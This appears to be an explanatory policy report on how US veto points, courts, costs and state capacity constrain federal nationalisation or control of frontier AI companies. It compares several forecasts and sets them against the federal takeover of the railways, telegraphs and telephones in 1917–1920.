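# Constraints on nationalisation and tight state control of AI development in the United States

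## What state control of AI would mean and who in Washington can block it

Private companies, known as frontier AI companies, build the most capable artificial intelligence in the United States. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their managers decide what to train, when to release it and whom to sell it to. The federal government could take over some or all of those decisions. The most extreme form is nationalisation, in which the government takes ownership of a company or an industry, or runs it in the owners' place. Under tight state control, the owners keep the company, but officials decide what it may build, release or sell, and to whom. Some writers on AI policy doubt that either will arrive through a single decision. They expect soft nationalisation, in which government control grows gradually through contracts, rules, security demands and shareholdings.

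Whether the United States nationalises or tightly controls AI development depends partly on how dangerous or valuable AI looks to the people in power, and partly on whether they can act on that view. Their ability to act depends much more on American institutions than on AI.

The Constitution divides federal authority among three branches, which is called the separation of powers. Congress writes the laws and approves federal spending. The president carries out the laws, commands the armed forces and can veto bills. The courts decide, once somebody sues, whether a law fits the Constitution and whether an official had the power to act as he did. Presidents also issue executive orders, which can look like laws but have legal force only if the authority for them comes from Congress or from Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's own powers, according to the Congressional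 Research Service's *Executive Orders*. Power that an existing act of Congress gives the president is called statutory authority, and a president needs it for most kinds of compulsion over AI companies.

### Five steps of control

Control comes in degrees. Five steps cover most of what people have proposed for AI, and they differ in who has to agree.

Step 1 is contract conditions. As a large customer, the government can write into a contract which uses a model must allow or how the supplier must guard it. Both the company and a federal agency, which answers to the president, must agree. Congress has already given general consent by approving the agency's budget and passing the laws on federal purchasing. A company that dislikes the terms can refuse them, but it would lose the business, and officials might retaliate in other ways.

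Step 2 is compulsory reporting or testing, under which a company must tell the government what it is training or hand over a model for examination. Congress must have authorised this, either in a new act or in an existing one such as the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defence. Without that authority, the president can only ask companies to cooperate. President Trump did so in June 2026, when he signed an order inviting AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the scheme is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch. The White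 House finalised its testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Step 3 is licensing, under which a company needs permission to train or release a model, or mandatory security, under which it must protect the model to a standard set by the government. A general scheme would almost certainly require a new act of Congress, and the courts might then have to decide whether it is constitutional. The line between steps 2 and 3 is blurry in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the administration's unpublished framework as a "de facto AI model licensing system" and points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers. That is a fair description of how a company might experience the framework if it thinks refusing would do it serious harm. But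 refusing a voluntary review breaks no law, unlike ignoring a licensing statute.

Step 4 is government shareholdings, and whose consent they need depends on whether the company is willing. In August 2025 the government bought 433 million shares in the chipmaker Intel, a 9.9 percent stake that made it the largest single shareholder. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, notes that much of the $8.9 billion price came from unpaid grants already promised to Intel under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises chip manufacture. Congress had voted that money for another purpose, and the administration and Intel agreed the share deal between themselves. By November 2026 Klaassen counted 40 companies in which Washington held a stake. Taking shares from unwilling companies would require an act of Congress, such as the bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the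 summer of 2026 to claim 50 percent of every "systemically important" company in the AI industry, from model developers to semiconductor manufacturers. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took his own proposal to Trump administration officials a few weeks later.

Step 5 is full direction or ownership, in which the government runs the company or buys it outright, whether or not the owners want to sell. On the usual reading, this requires a statute, money from Congress to pay the owners (the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation) and courts that uphold the action. President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without a statute, and the Supreme Court stopped him.

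The steps are ordered from less control to more, but a higher step does not always need more people to agree. A negotiated shareholding (step 4) can proceed with the agreement of only the president and the company's board, while a licensing rule (step 3) must pass Congress even though it leaves ownership unchanged. Owning a tenth of a company's shares does not by itself let the holder tell the company what to train.

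### How a bill becomes law, counted in votes

A veto point is a stage at which a person or body can stop a measure. A federal bill faces many of them. It must pass through subcommittees, full committees and a floor vote in the House of Representatives, then through the same stages in the Senate, and both chambers must pass identical text. The House has 435 members, so a majority is 218 votes if all members vote. The Senate has 100 members, but a simple majority is usually not enough to pass a bill there.

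A minority of senators can block a bill by refusing to end debate, a practice known as the filibuster. Ending debate takes 60 votes, so 41 senators can stop a bill that the other 59 support. *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) traces the practice to 1806, when the Senate removed its procedure for closing debate by simple majority. Senators once had to stand and talk to keep a filibuster going, but now they need only object. Most presidential nominees have been exempt from the 60-vote rule since 2013, and bills on spending and taxes can pass with 51 votes through budget reconciliation, which strictly limits their content. A fund to buy shares in AI companies might just fit within those limits, but a licensing rule for AI models probably would not.

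Fifty-one senators could also abolish the filibuster at any time by voting to set a new precedent. Trump spent much of 2026 urging Republican senators to do this so that they could pass a voter ID bill, but their leader, John Thune, repeatedly said he did not have the votes. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) describes how some senators put their positions in writing. The Democrats won the Senate in November and then kept Chuck Schumer as their leader over a challenger who wanted to abolish the rule. Schumer has not committed himself either way. Given this, the 60-vote rule will probably remain in 2027.

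A bill that clears both chambers goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate when everyone votes. It rarely succeeds, having overridden about 7 percent of vetoes according to *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* (Moe and Howell, 1999).

Two theories in political science predict how these obstacles affect policy. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) defines veto players as the people and bodies who must agree before policy can change. The US Constitution names three: the president, the House and the Senate. The policies that every veto player prefers to the present one form the winset of the status quo. The winset shrinks as veto players become more numerous, further apart in their views and more united internally. When it is small, large changes cannot happen, which Tsebelis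 calls policy stability. Britain, with a single veto player on this count, can change policy abruptly, while the United States mostly cannot. Tsebelis does not treat stability as good or bad in itself, since that depends on whether one likes the status quo. The theory's prediction about judges and officials also bears on AI. They grow more active and independent where legislators find it hard to change the law, because nobody can easily correct them with a new statute.

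In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Keith Krehbiel asks the narrower question of whose vote decides. His subject is gridlock, the persistent failure to pass major laws that majorities in Congress, or the president, seem to prefer to the status quo. Magazinnik's MIT lecture course, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, presents the model as a game in four moves. The model orders all the legislators from those who want the least of some policy to those who want the most.

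1. The legislator in the middle of the line proposes a bill or leaves things alone.
2. The senator whose vote would complete the three-fifths, the filibuster pivot, decides whether debate ends.
3. The president signs or vetoes.
4. After a veto, the legislator whose vote would complete the two-thirds, the veto pivot, decides whether Congress overrides.

Congress cannot change an existing policy that lies between the pivots, because any change would make at least one of them worse off. The further apart the pivots are, the less Congress gets done. Gridlock can therefore occur even when one party holds both Congress and the White House, and the bills that do pass tend to have large bipartisan majorities.

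Magazinnik notes that the model omits parties, interest groups and local spending deals, and assumes that everyone's views fit on a single line. Views on AI do not obviously fit on one, since a senator may want strict rules on weapons uses and none on chatbots. The 60-vote threshold dates only from 1975, and filibusters were much rarer before then, so it is a poor guide to what Congress could do about railways in 1917 or atomic energy in 1946. The model is still among the best ways to count votes in the 2020s.

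A hypothetical bill before the Congress that takes office in January 2027 would require companies to get a federal licence before training a frontier model. Democrats had won 260 House seats by early December 2026, with two races still open (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). They will have 56 votes in the Senate. This example assumes, unrealistically, that every Democrat supports the bill and every Republican opposes it.

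Suppose a bill to put AI development under state control passes the House with 260 votes, 42 more than it needs. In the Senate, 56 members support it and 44 oppose it, so it fails, 4 votes short of the 60 needed to end debate. If 4 Republican senators changed their minds, the bill would pass, but President Trump, who holds the veto until January 2029, could veto it. An override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and supporters would have only 260 and 60. The bill would then fail even though 320 of the 535 members of Congress, almost 60 percent, had voted for it. The president's side needs to hold only one chamber to sustain a veto, and 34 senators, about 6 percent of Congress, are enough.

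### When the president has already acted

A president can also use the veto to keep controls in place. Suppose the president orders federal agencies to buy AI only from companies that submit their models for government testing, and the same 260 representatives and 60 senators want to cancel the order. Congress may nullify an order that rests on power it delegated, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but only by passing a law. If the president vetoes it, the order's opponents fall 30 votes short of an override in the House and 7 short in the Senate, the same margins by which they failed to impose controls.

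This is the core of the theory of unilateral action, meaning steps that a president takes by order without a new law. In *Power without Persuasion*, William Howell (2003) argues that acting this way gives presidents two advantages, contrary to an older view that they are weak and get their way mainly by persuading others. The president moves first, so Congress and the courts face an accomplished fact, and he acts alone, without having to assemble a majority. Congress must then clear every veto point to undo what he did, so he needs to hold only one to stop it. The libertarian Cato Institute (2022) likewise complains that, with orders on immigration and tariffs, the hurdles meant to force deliberation end up protecting the president's actions.

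Moe and Howell also show why a sensible president orders less control than he wants. Their model can be illustrated with invented numbers, on a scale of AI policy from 0, no control, to 100, full government direction. Policy starts at 0. The middle member of Congress wants 30, the veto pivot wants 50 and the president wants 80. If only Congress can act, it passes 30, and the president signs because he prefers 30 to 0. If the president can act alone, he orders 50. Most of Congress would prefer 30, but he vetoes their bill, and the veto pivot won't help override him because 50 is exactly what she wants. If he ordered 80 instead, she would join the majority and Congress would override his veto, because 30 is closer to her 50 than 80 is.

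Moe and Howell think Congress is weaker than the sketch suggests. Members of Congress share an interest in defending its powers, but each judges a president's order by what it does for their own district or state. Congress also tends to delegate power broadly when a subject calls for expertise, speed or secrecy, or when members would rather not take a divisive decision themselves. Moe and Howell expect this more often in foreign policy than in domestic policy. If officials come to treat AI mainly as a matter of national security, the president will probably have more room to act.

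Howell reports that presidents issued 10,203 executive orders between 1920 and 1998, including about sixteen a year on regulating the domestic economy. In 2001, when a bill to put airport security under federal control looked doomed in the Senate, President Bush threatened to do it by executive order. Howell's closest examples to nationalisation come from the Second World War, when President Roosevelt used executive orders to take over aviation plants, shipbuilders and thousands of coal companies. The courts overturned none of these takeovers. Howell calls them clear violations of the Takings Clause, which seems too strong as a general claim because the clause allows the government to take property for public use if it pays compensation.

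The theory has limits too, because an order cannot appropriate money and the next president can quickly cancel it, much as Bush did with several of Clinton's environmental rules. Moe and Howell expect Congress to fight back when an order hurts organised and powerful constituencies, such as the largest technology companies. An order those companies accept should therefore last much longer than one they oppose. The main uncertainty is how the courts would respond. Moe and Howell doubted that judges would often stop a president, whereas Tsebelis's argument suggests that American judges would be bold because Congress can so seldom correct them. Roosevelt's seizures fit Moe and Howell's view, while Truman's defeat over the steel mills fits Tsebelis's.

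If the theory is roughly right, state control over AI is likely to grow where a president can act first, by awarding contracts, pressing companies to accept voluntary testing, and taking shares in willing companies. Licensing and outright ownership will probably stay rare.

### Party beliefs and civil liberties

Party beliefs could stop measures that the vote counts would allow. Republicans have long presented themselves as the party of free enterprise, and most Democrats would sooner regulate a company than own it, so steps 4 and 5 would probably find few sponsors. Adam Thierer made the free-market case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same month, however, Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, found Trump and Sanders both open to partial public ownership of AI companies.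 A Republican administration also bought a stake in Intel. Republicans may accept shares from a willing company but still resist compulsion. If so, Republican legislators are likely to oppose licensing and seizure even when their own president wants them.

Civil-liberties law is a different sort of barrier because Congress cannot remove it without a constitutional amendment. The First Amendment protects speech, and some courts have treated software as speech. Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a government ban or permission requirement that comes before publication. If releasing a model counts as publishing, requiring a licence to release one looks much like prior restraint. The claim to test against the cases is therefore that courts will block or narrow step 3 even after Congress has passed it. Civil-liberties law should matter much less for contracts and negotiated shareholdings,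 because the company has agreed to the terms. It also depends on somebody being willing to sue, and a company that gets part of its revenue from federal contracts may choose not to.

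## Predictions that Washington will, or will not, take over AI development

The vote counts suggest that Washington would find it hard to take over AI companies. Several writers have predicted what it will do, and the best known of them expected something close to a takeover by 2028.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company dismissed him that spring. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. Aschenbrenner thought such a project was desirable, but his main claim was that it would happen whether people liked it or not.

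He expected models to outdo people with doctorates by about 2026 and to start automating office work a year or two later. Leading scientists, executives and officials would gradually agree that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, was close. Then something would frighten Washington, perhaps a model that helped novices make biological weapons or the discovery that Chinese spies had got inside the leading labs. The companies would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

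His reasons are mostly about defence. He expects superintelligence to make the existing American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and he doubts that any government would leave a chief executive in command of such a weapon. He also argues that no private company could protect its models from a determined Chinese espionage campaign without help from the intelligence agencies. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow in a year when the situation changed every week.

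Institutional obstacles hardly figure in the forecast. Aschenbrenner concedes that Washington is dysfunctional and expects it to act late and clumsily, but he offers two precedents for sudden action. In early 2020 officials played down the coronavirus for weeks, and then Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941. Both cases show that the American government can move fast once a threat is obvious to everyone, but they are weaker evidence that it would take over companies. Most recipients of pandemic money had no reason to resist it, and in 1941 there was no atomic industry to take over. By contrast, a forced merger of AI companies would take decisions away from some of the richest firms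 in the world.

The forecast is also hard to test. Aschenbrenner says the project need not be literal nationalisation and might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. If the forecast is read loosely, almost any large defence contract would prove him right. A fairer test uses the parts he specified: the merger, the trillions from Congress and the secure site. He will have been wrong if none of these has happened by the end of 2028, even though AI is as powerful as he expected and officials know it.

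The technical half of Aschenbrenner's forecast has done well. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a New Yorker article according to which spending on AI infrastructure now rivals the US defence budget and AI outperforms people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. The political half has done badly so far. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a commentator's scorecard, finds that by May 2026 the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had loosened the chip export controls he expected it to tighten. The Genesis Mission, an executive order of November 2025, used the language of the Manhattan Project without adopting its structure. The scorecard's explanation, which seems right, is that extending a trend to a date works for computing power and electricity demand but poorly for elections and coalitions. Private investors have also paid for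 much of the building that Aschenbrenner expected Congress to fund, which removes one reason for the companies to merge.

Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, and has brought his technical forecasts forward. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Is Now Building Itself* that his investor letter of 24 November 2026 forecasts about three years of AI progress in 2027 alone. The letter puts full superintelligence in 2028, according to Dina (2026) in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. His 2024 essay had said 2030. The letter also backs Anthropic as an investment, which is slightly odd for somebody who expects the state to absorb the leading labs, although shareholders can profit from defence work, as Lockheed Martin's do. If his new dates are right, officials will have more cause for alarm but less time to organise a response.

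### Cheng and Katzke's many levers

Two months after the essay appeared, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, called predictions of a Manhattan Project for AI reductive. They agreed with Aschenbrenner that worries about national security would draw the government in, but thought a single takeover unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons.

Their political argument is that American policymakers believe in private competition and have moved work into the private sector since the 1980s. Their practical argument is that frontier AI is far larger than nuclear research was in 1941. It had attracted more than $1 trillion of private funding and employed tens of thousands of people. Several leading labs sit inside, or depend on, companies worth over $1 trillion each, and those companies have built their long-term plans around the labs' models, so the government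 could not easily buy a lab alone. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, was worth $3 trillion when they wrote, and they saw no feasible way for the state to buy it. By the time of *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* it was worth $5.2 trillion. Shareholders whose investments would suffer in a takeover would also bring legal challenges.

Cheng and Katzke expect officials to choose from thirteen groups of policy levers instead. These include oversight of a lab's daily operations, limits on large training runs, vetting of customers and staff, compulsory cybersecurity and the purchase of shares. Officials would use whichever combination met current security needs, and would turn to a full takeover only as a last resort. Even in the harshest of their three hypothetical scenarios, set in 2035, the government acquires only one company, a biotech startup whose AI technique makes it easy to design viruses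 that target particular ethnic groups. It also bans private research into the technique.

Cheng and Katzke's forecast would be wrong about the form of control if the government nationalised a leading AI company in one step, and wrong about the direction if security worries grew for years but control did not. The second outcome looked like a real possibility in 2025. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, published that year, points out that the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI development, a duty to share safety-test results, had recently lapsed with the order that created it. Control then grew again in 2026 through voluntary testing and shareholdings. The forecast has held up fairly well, although control has grown less steadily than "progressively" implies.

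In replies to readers after publication, they distinguished owning frontier AI from controlling it, and wrote that the government probably wanted only certain kinds of control, over cyber operations, weapons and China's access to the technology. They also allowed that total nationalisation might still happen after officials had tried smaller measures for two to five years and found them inadequate. These refinements make the forecast more plausible but also harder to refute, because a takeover in 2029 that followed several failed measures would be consistent with it.

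### Belfield's obstacles

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a University of Cambridge paper, Haydn Belfield (2024) calls nationalisation "very unlikely", citing cost, legal challenges, a lack of state capacity, and American ideology and practice. These obstacles differ in strength, and some apply much more to state ownership than to state control.

Cost is the clearest constraint on nationalisation. Buying the leading companies at market price would take trillions of dollars. Investors valued Anthropic alone at $380 billion in February 2026 (Grogan 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*). That is more than 40 times what the government paid for its tenth of Intel. The government could avoid this expense by seizing the companies without paying, but they would fight the seizure in the courts and in Congress. Belfield adds that technology companies make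 up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 share index, and no administration would want to crash the stock market by cutting them off from AI profits. An order about which models a company may release costs the Treasury very little by comparison.

Control also depends on state capacity. Washington has had little interest or experience in running large industries for decades, and it would need the companies' active help, because the people who know how to use the chips could resign even if the government seized the data centres. This is probably Belfield's best argument, because it would still hold if Congress funded a takeover and the courts approved it.

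Of the obstacles to state control, ideology has weakened the most. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocks Republicans who used to call Democrats socialists and now welcome government stakes in private companies. That change weakens the objection to shareholdings much more than the objection to takeovers.

Belfield expects a public-private partnership if the state gets involved in building frontier AI, and would like American allies to join it. The model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin led the work, several allied governments shared the cost and the United States kept first access. Washington would arrange land, permits, energy and security, and the companies would profit. Aschenbrenner, who also mentions Lockheed Martin, has something rather similar in mind. But he expects alarm to push the companies together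 within a few years, while Belfield thinks such institutions may take years or decades and depend on willing partners.

The Defense Production Act could make companies' cooperation less voluntary. Belfield reads it mainly as a power to have government orders filled first, which is less intrusive than directing a company. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* says that, read literally, the act seems to let the government go further and monopolise the computing resources needed for frontier training. Everybody outside a government project would then have to stop training frontier models, though no company would have changed ownership. The paper adds that it is contested whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. If a president did this and the courts agreed, Belfield would still be right about nationalisation but wrong about the need for willing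 partners. A compulsory purchase of a leading lab would refute Belfield's main claim.

### The argument from security pressure

By 2025 some writers thought the existing arrangement could not last. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four futures, including a US national project and a "light-touch" world in which companies carry on with little interference. They have seen no credible account of how the light-touch world stays stable, because governments will want more say as AI gains military and economic weight. They nevertheless consider a national project unacceptably risky, and their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants an international halt to dangerous AI development.

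The fullest version of the argument is the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from mid-2026. It starts from Anthropic's decision to release a model called Mythos only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. The essay argues that a company that does this has "already conceded the central premise behind state control", that some models are too consequential to launch like ordinary products. The company already restricts access, monitors users and coordinates with officials, so the remaining question is who makes the final decision. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was partly about that question. A forum post from the same year, *Dawn of the “national security” tier of AI*, puts the government's side more crudely, saying that officials will not tolerate private companies with more hacking power than the National Security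 Agency.

The Cairo Review essay expects control to grow in stages. First the government gets visibility, through reports and model tests. Then it gets a say over risky training runs and releases. After that it draws the labs into classified work and directs some of their computing capacity. A formal takeover becomes a serious option only if those measures fail or a crisis intervenes. Four things could speed this up:

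- a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold
- a major training run that officials learn about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a Chinese breakthrough

The essay's most useful claim is that control will advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. That fits Howell's account of presidents who act first and leave Congress to react. But officials also retreat. Even after the alarm over Mythos, the order of June 2026 rejected licensing in favour of voluntary testing. The essay also acknowledges a commercial constraint. If Washington can interrupt access to American models, foreign customers have a reason to choose Chinese ones that they can download and keep. The forecast would look wrong if a leading company released a powerful model over officials' open objections and faced no consequences.

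Grogan points out that a government with its own copy of an openly released model can use it without asking any company's permission. If the military can get what it needs from a model it already holds, it has less reason to control the companies, at least for its own uses, though it would still worry about what they sell to others. This point holds even though his wider argument depends on the claim that ever-larger training runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains, which the models of 2026 have contradicted.

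### Will the government own AI companies, or control them?

When people ask whether the government will "take over" AI, they often combine the questions of ownership and control. The forecasts are easier to compare when the two are listed in separate columns.

| Forecast | Will the government own the companies? | Will it control them? |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Possibly, but the project does not need it | Yes, by 2027 or 2028 |
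| Cheng and Katzke | Only as a last resort | Yes, gradually and mainly for national security |
| Belfield | Very unlikely | Partly, through a partnership that the companies join willingly |
| Cairo Review | Only after a crisis or the failure of milder measures | Yes, increasingly, over access and release |

None of these predictions has government ownership as the most likely outcome. Most of the disagreement is about how much control the state will have, how soon, and whether the companies will have agreed to it.

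Government ownership and government control can exist separately. The government holds Intel shares without running Intel, and it could monopolise advanced chips without owning an AI company. Evidence about one is therefore poor evidence about the other. A new federal shareholding in an AI company would not confirm Aschenbrenner's prediction if the company's managers still decided what to train, and his prediction could come true without any such shareholding.

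Belfield gives the most weight to institutions, arguing that compensation, lawsuits and a shortage of capable officials would rule out nationalisation even if the government wanted it. Aschenbrenner gives the most weight to the size of the perceived threat and expects institutions mainly to cause delay. Cheng and Katzke fall between the two. They think security fears determine how much control the government seeks, while law and politics determine which tools it uses. The Cairo Review essay takes a similar position to theirs but gives more weight to the possibility that a sudden shock could change the outcome.

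The main question is whether enough fear would overcome the obstacles. A frightened Congress could overcome some of them by finding 60 votes in the Senate and borrowing a trillion dollars to compensate shareholders. But the government would still lack people who know how to run a frontier lab, and the courts might still object if the president acted without Congress. Officials also take time to become as alarmed as researchers are. If their alarm builds over several years, they will probably try less drastic measures first, as Cheng and Katzke expect. If it builds within a few weeks, as alarm about Covid did in March 2020, Aschenbrenner's forecast is more likely to prove right.

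## Federal control of railways, telegraphs and telephones, 1917–1920

The federal government has taken over whole industries before. It ran most of the country's railways from the end of 1917 to March 1920, and the telegraph and telephone systems for a year from August 1918. Shareholders kept their property in both cases, so this was nationalisation in the sense that the government ran the companies in the owners' place. Very few members of Congress voted against federal control.

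### Taking the railways

President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 under a power Congress had granted while the country was still at peace. A clause in the army appropriations act of 29 August 1916 let the president, in time of war, take possession of any transportation system through the Secretary of War. He could use it to move troops and war material, or for other purposes connected with the emergency that were "needful or desirable". Once the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, he could invoke the clause without another vote in Congress.

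By late 1917 the railways could not carry the wartime traffic. Their costs had risen while their prices were fixed, and some had gone into receivership, according to History.com's *U.S. government takes over control of nation's railroads* (2009). That December the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which regulated the railways, told Congress that the companies' voluntary cooperation could never fix the network. The ICC proposed either suspending most of the antitrust laws so that the railways could operate as one system, or putting them all under federal control, according to the magazine *Financial History* (2024). So part of the trouble was that the law required the companies to compete when the war effort needed them to pool their cars and tracks. Wilson chose federal control, explaining in *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems* that mobilising the country's resources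 required a single authority over transport.

Wilson's proclamation of 26 December (Wilson 1917) took effect at noon on 28 December. It made William McAdoo, who was also Treasury Secretary, Director General of Railroads. The existing boards, managers and workers carried on under their companies' names until McAdoo ordered otherwise, but his orders overrode those of every other authority, including state regulators.

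This arrangement partly answers Belfield's objection that the federal government lacks the people to run a large industry. It lacked them in 1917 too, so it used the companies' own staff. But McAdoo also raised railway wages, which gave most workers good reason to stay. Higher pay would do less to keep leading AI researchers, who are already rich.

### How the government paid the owners

Congress settled the terms three months after the takeover. The U.S. Congress's Federal Control Act (1918) let the president guarantee each railway an annual payment based on its past earnings:

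maximum annual payment = total operating income for the three years to 30 June 1917 ÷ 3

If a railway had earned $8 million, $10 million and $12 million in those years, the government could guarantee it $10 million a year. If it then earned $7 million under federal control, the Treasury had to pay the other $3 million, and if it earned $13 million, the Treasury kept the extra $3 million. The owners therefore bore almost none of the risk. The Northern Pacific, a large western railway, agreed on $30,130,068.81 a year, according to a later court opinion by Judge Williams. That is about $65 million over the 26 months of federal control.

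If a railway and the government could not agree on compensation, the president could pay up to 90 percent of the estimated amount in the meantime. The railway could argue for more before three referees and then, if necessary, in the Court of Claims. The government also had to return each line in about as good repair as it had found it. In exchange, companies could not raise their dividends without the president's approval. The act set aside $500 million to cover costs. Compensation depended on actual interference, so the U.S. Supreme Court later refused to award any to a company whose line the government had formally taken over but left alone.

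The House passed its version by 337 votes to 6 on 28 February 1918, according to the roll-call database Voteview's *65th Congress > House > Vote 91*. The final text passed the Senate by 47 to 8 (Voteview) and the House by 306 to 26 (Voteview). Legislators argued more about how much to pay for the railways than about whether to take them. The three years in the formula included some of the most profitable the railways had ever had, and Senator Albert Cummins of Iowa tried to cap the owners' net income at a percentage of their stock's face value. The Senate rejected a cap of 5 percent by 46 votes to 19 (Voteview) and one of 7 percent by 47 to 27 (Voteview).

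A formula based on past earnings suits a mature industry but would work badly for AI companies, because investors value them mostly for expected future profits. The act let the president pay more where the three-year average was plainly unfair, and an AI company would certainly ask for similar treatment. Settling compensation could then require a court to decide how much superintelligence is worth, which no court is well placed to do.

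### What federal operation cost

Federal operation of the railways lost the Treasury about $1.1 billion by the usual estimate, more than twice what Congress had first set aside. McAdoo raised freight rates by roughly a quarter in May 1918 and increased passenger fares too, but wages and other costs grew faster than revenue. Bad management caused only part of the loss. The government had promised the owners profits equal to those of good years, and it held off a second general rate rise in 1919 although costs were still climbing. It also invested in equipment and improvements that lasted. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads* reports 100,000 new railway cars and about $1 billion of investment.

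### Telegraphs and telephones

The case for taking over the telegraphs and telephones was much weaker than for the railways. No existing law allowed Wilson to do it, so Congress passed a joint resolution, which has the force of law once the president signs it. The House approved it on 5 July 1918 by 222 votes to 4 (Voteview), and Wilson signed it on 16 July. It let him take over any telegraph, telephone, marine cable or radio system whenever he thought this necessary for national security or defence.

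Six days later Wilson took control of every telegraph and telephone system in the country. His order, in the President of the United States' *Proclamations, 1918* (1918), says this was necessary but not why. A newspaper report from that month, *Approves Wire Control Bill*, points to disputes over wages and the workers' right to organise. A strike by telegraph operators would have hurt the war effort, but Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems*, a blog post on the history, finds no specific wartime need that clearly justified taking the telephones as well. Wilson put the systems under Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who for years before the war had wanted the Post Office to own them.

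The payment rule for telegraphs and telephones was simpler than the one for railways. The president decided what compensation was fair, and an owner who disagreed received 75 percent of that sum and could sue for more. In practice, Burleson signed contracts with the telephone companies in October 1918 that fixed their compensation and gave the government their revenue. He then set new rates, many higher than state regulators had allowed.

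### The states lose in the Supreme Court

The companies had little reason to sue, since the government was paying them. The states sued because they had lost control of local prices, and on 2 June 1919 the Supreme Court ruled against them in three cases.

North Dakota objected to McAdoo's rates for journeys wholly inside the state, and 37 states supported it with a brief. The North Dakota Supreme Court ordered McAdoo to return to the state's lower rates, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that order in *Northern Pac. Ry. Co. v. North Dakota* (1919). Chief Justice Edward White reasoned that the Federal Control Act let the president set rates, and that the federal war power overrides any state power that conflicts with it. Nobody in the case disputed that Congress could pass the act, so the argument was mostly about what the act meant.

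South Dakota went further, arguing that nothing in the summer of 1918 had justified taking over the telephones and attacking the government's motives. In *Dakota Cent. Tel. Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), White wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that such complaints were "beyond the reach of judicial power". Congress had given the president the power to decide, and judges could not overrule him for using it unwisely. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented without giving reasons. The Court dismissed a similar suit in *State of Kansas v. Burleson* (1919) on the same grounds.

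These rulings are very favourable to presidents, but they apply only where Congress has clearly granted the power, which it had not done when Truman seized the steel mills in 1952. The rulings also leave owners free to sue over the amount of compensation.

### Why control ended

Congress set time limits on both takeovers. The Federal Control Act allowed control of the railways for at most 21 months after the formal end of the war. In the Act, Congress also declared that it was emergency legislation and expressed no view on who should own railways in future. The wire resolution was due to expire with the peace treaty, but Congress ended wire control sooner. Higher telephone charges and Burleson's quarrels with the workers had made it unpopular, and a new law returned the lines to their owners at the end of July 1919.

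McAdoo wanted five more years of federal control of the railways, arguing that it had not had a fair test in peacetime, but Congress refused. The railway unions backed a plan by their lawyer, Glenn Plumb, for permanent public ownership. Under the Plumb Plan, the government would have bought the railways by giving their owners bonds. A public corporation would have run them under a board of fifteen, with five directors chosen by the president, five by the managers and five by the other employees. The employees and the government would have shared any surplus.

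Representative Thetus Sims of Tennessee introduced the Plumb plan as a bill in August 1919. He had sponsored the House measures on railway compensation and wire control, which had passed with 337 and 222 votes, but this bill died in committee. Most legislators who had accepted federal control had never wanted federal ownership. The war was over, Republicans had won both chambers in November 1918, and the government was losing money on the railways. Owners and most business groups opposed the plan. Opponents called it Bolshevik, an effective charge in a year of large strikes and widespread fear of revolution.

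Wilson returned the railways to private management on 1 March 1920 (vLex, *United States v. Pittsburgh Ry Co*), but under tighter regulation than in 1916, and that regulation lasted far longer than government operation had. The *Transportation Act of 1920* gave the ICC power over building and abandoning lines, and made railways hand over part of any earnings above 6 percent to help weaker ones, as the railway history *USRA and Utah Railroads* describes. The return to private management did not quickly fix the industry's finances, since its net income fell by almost 67 percent in 1919–20.

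### Section 706 and AI

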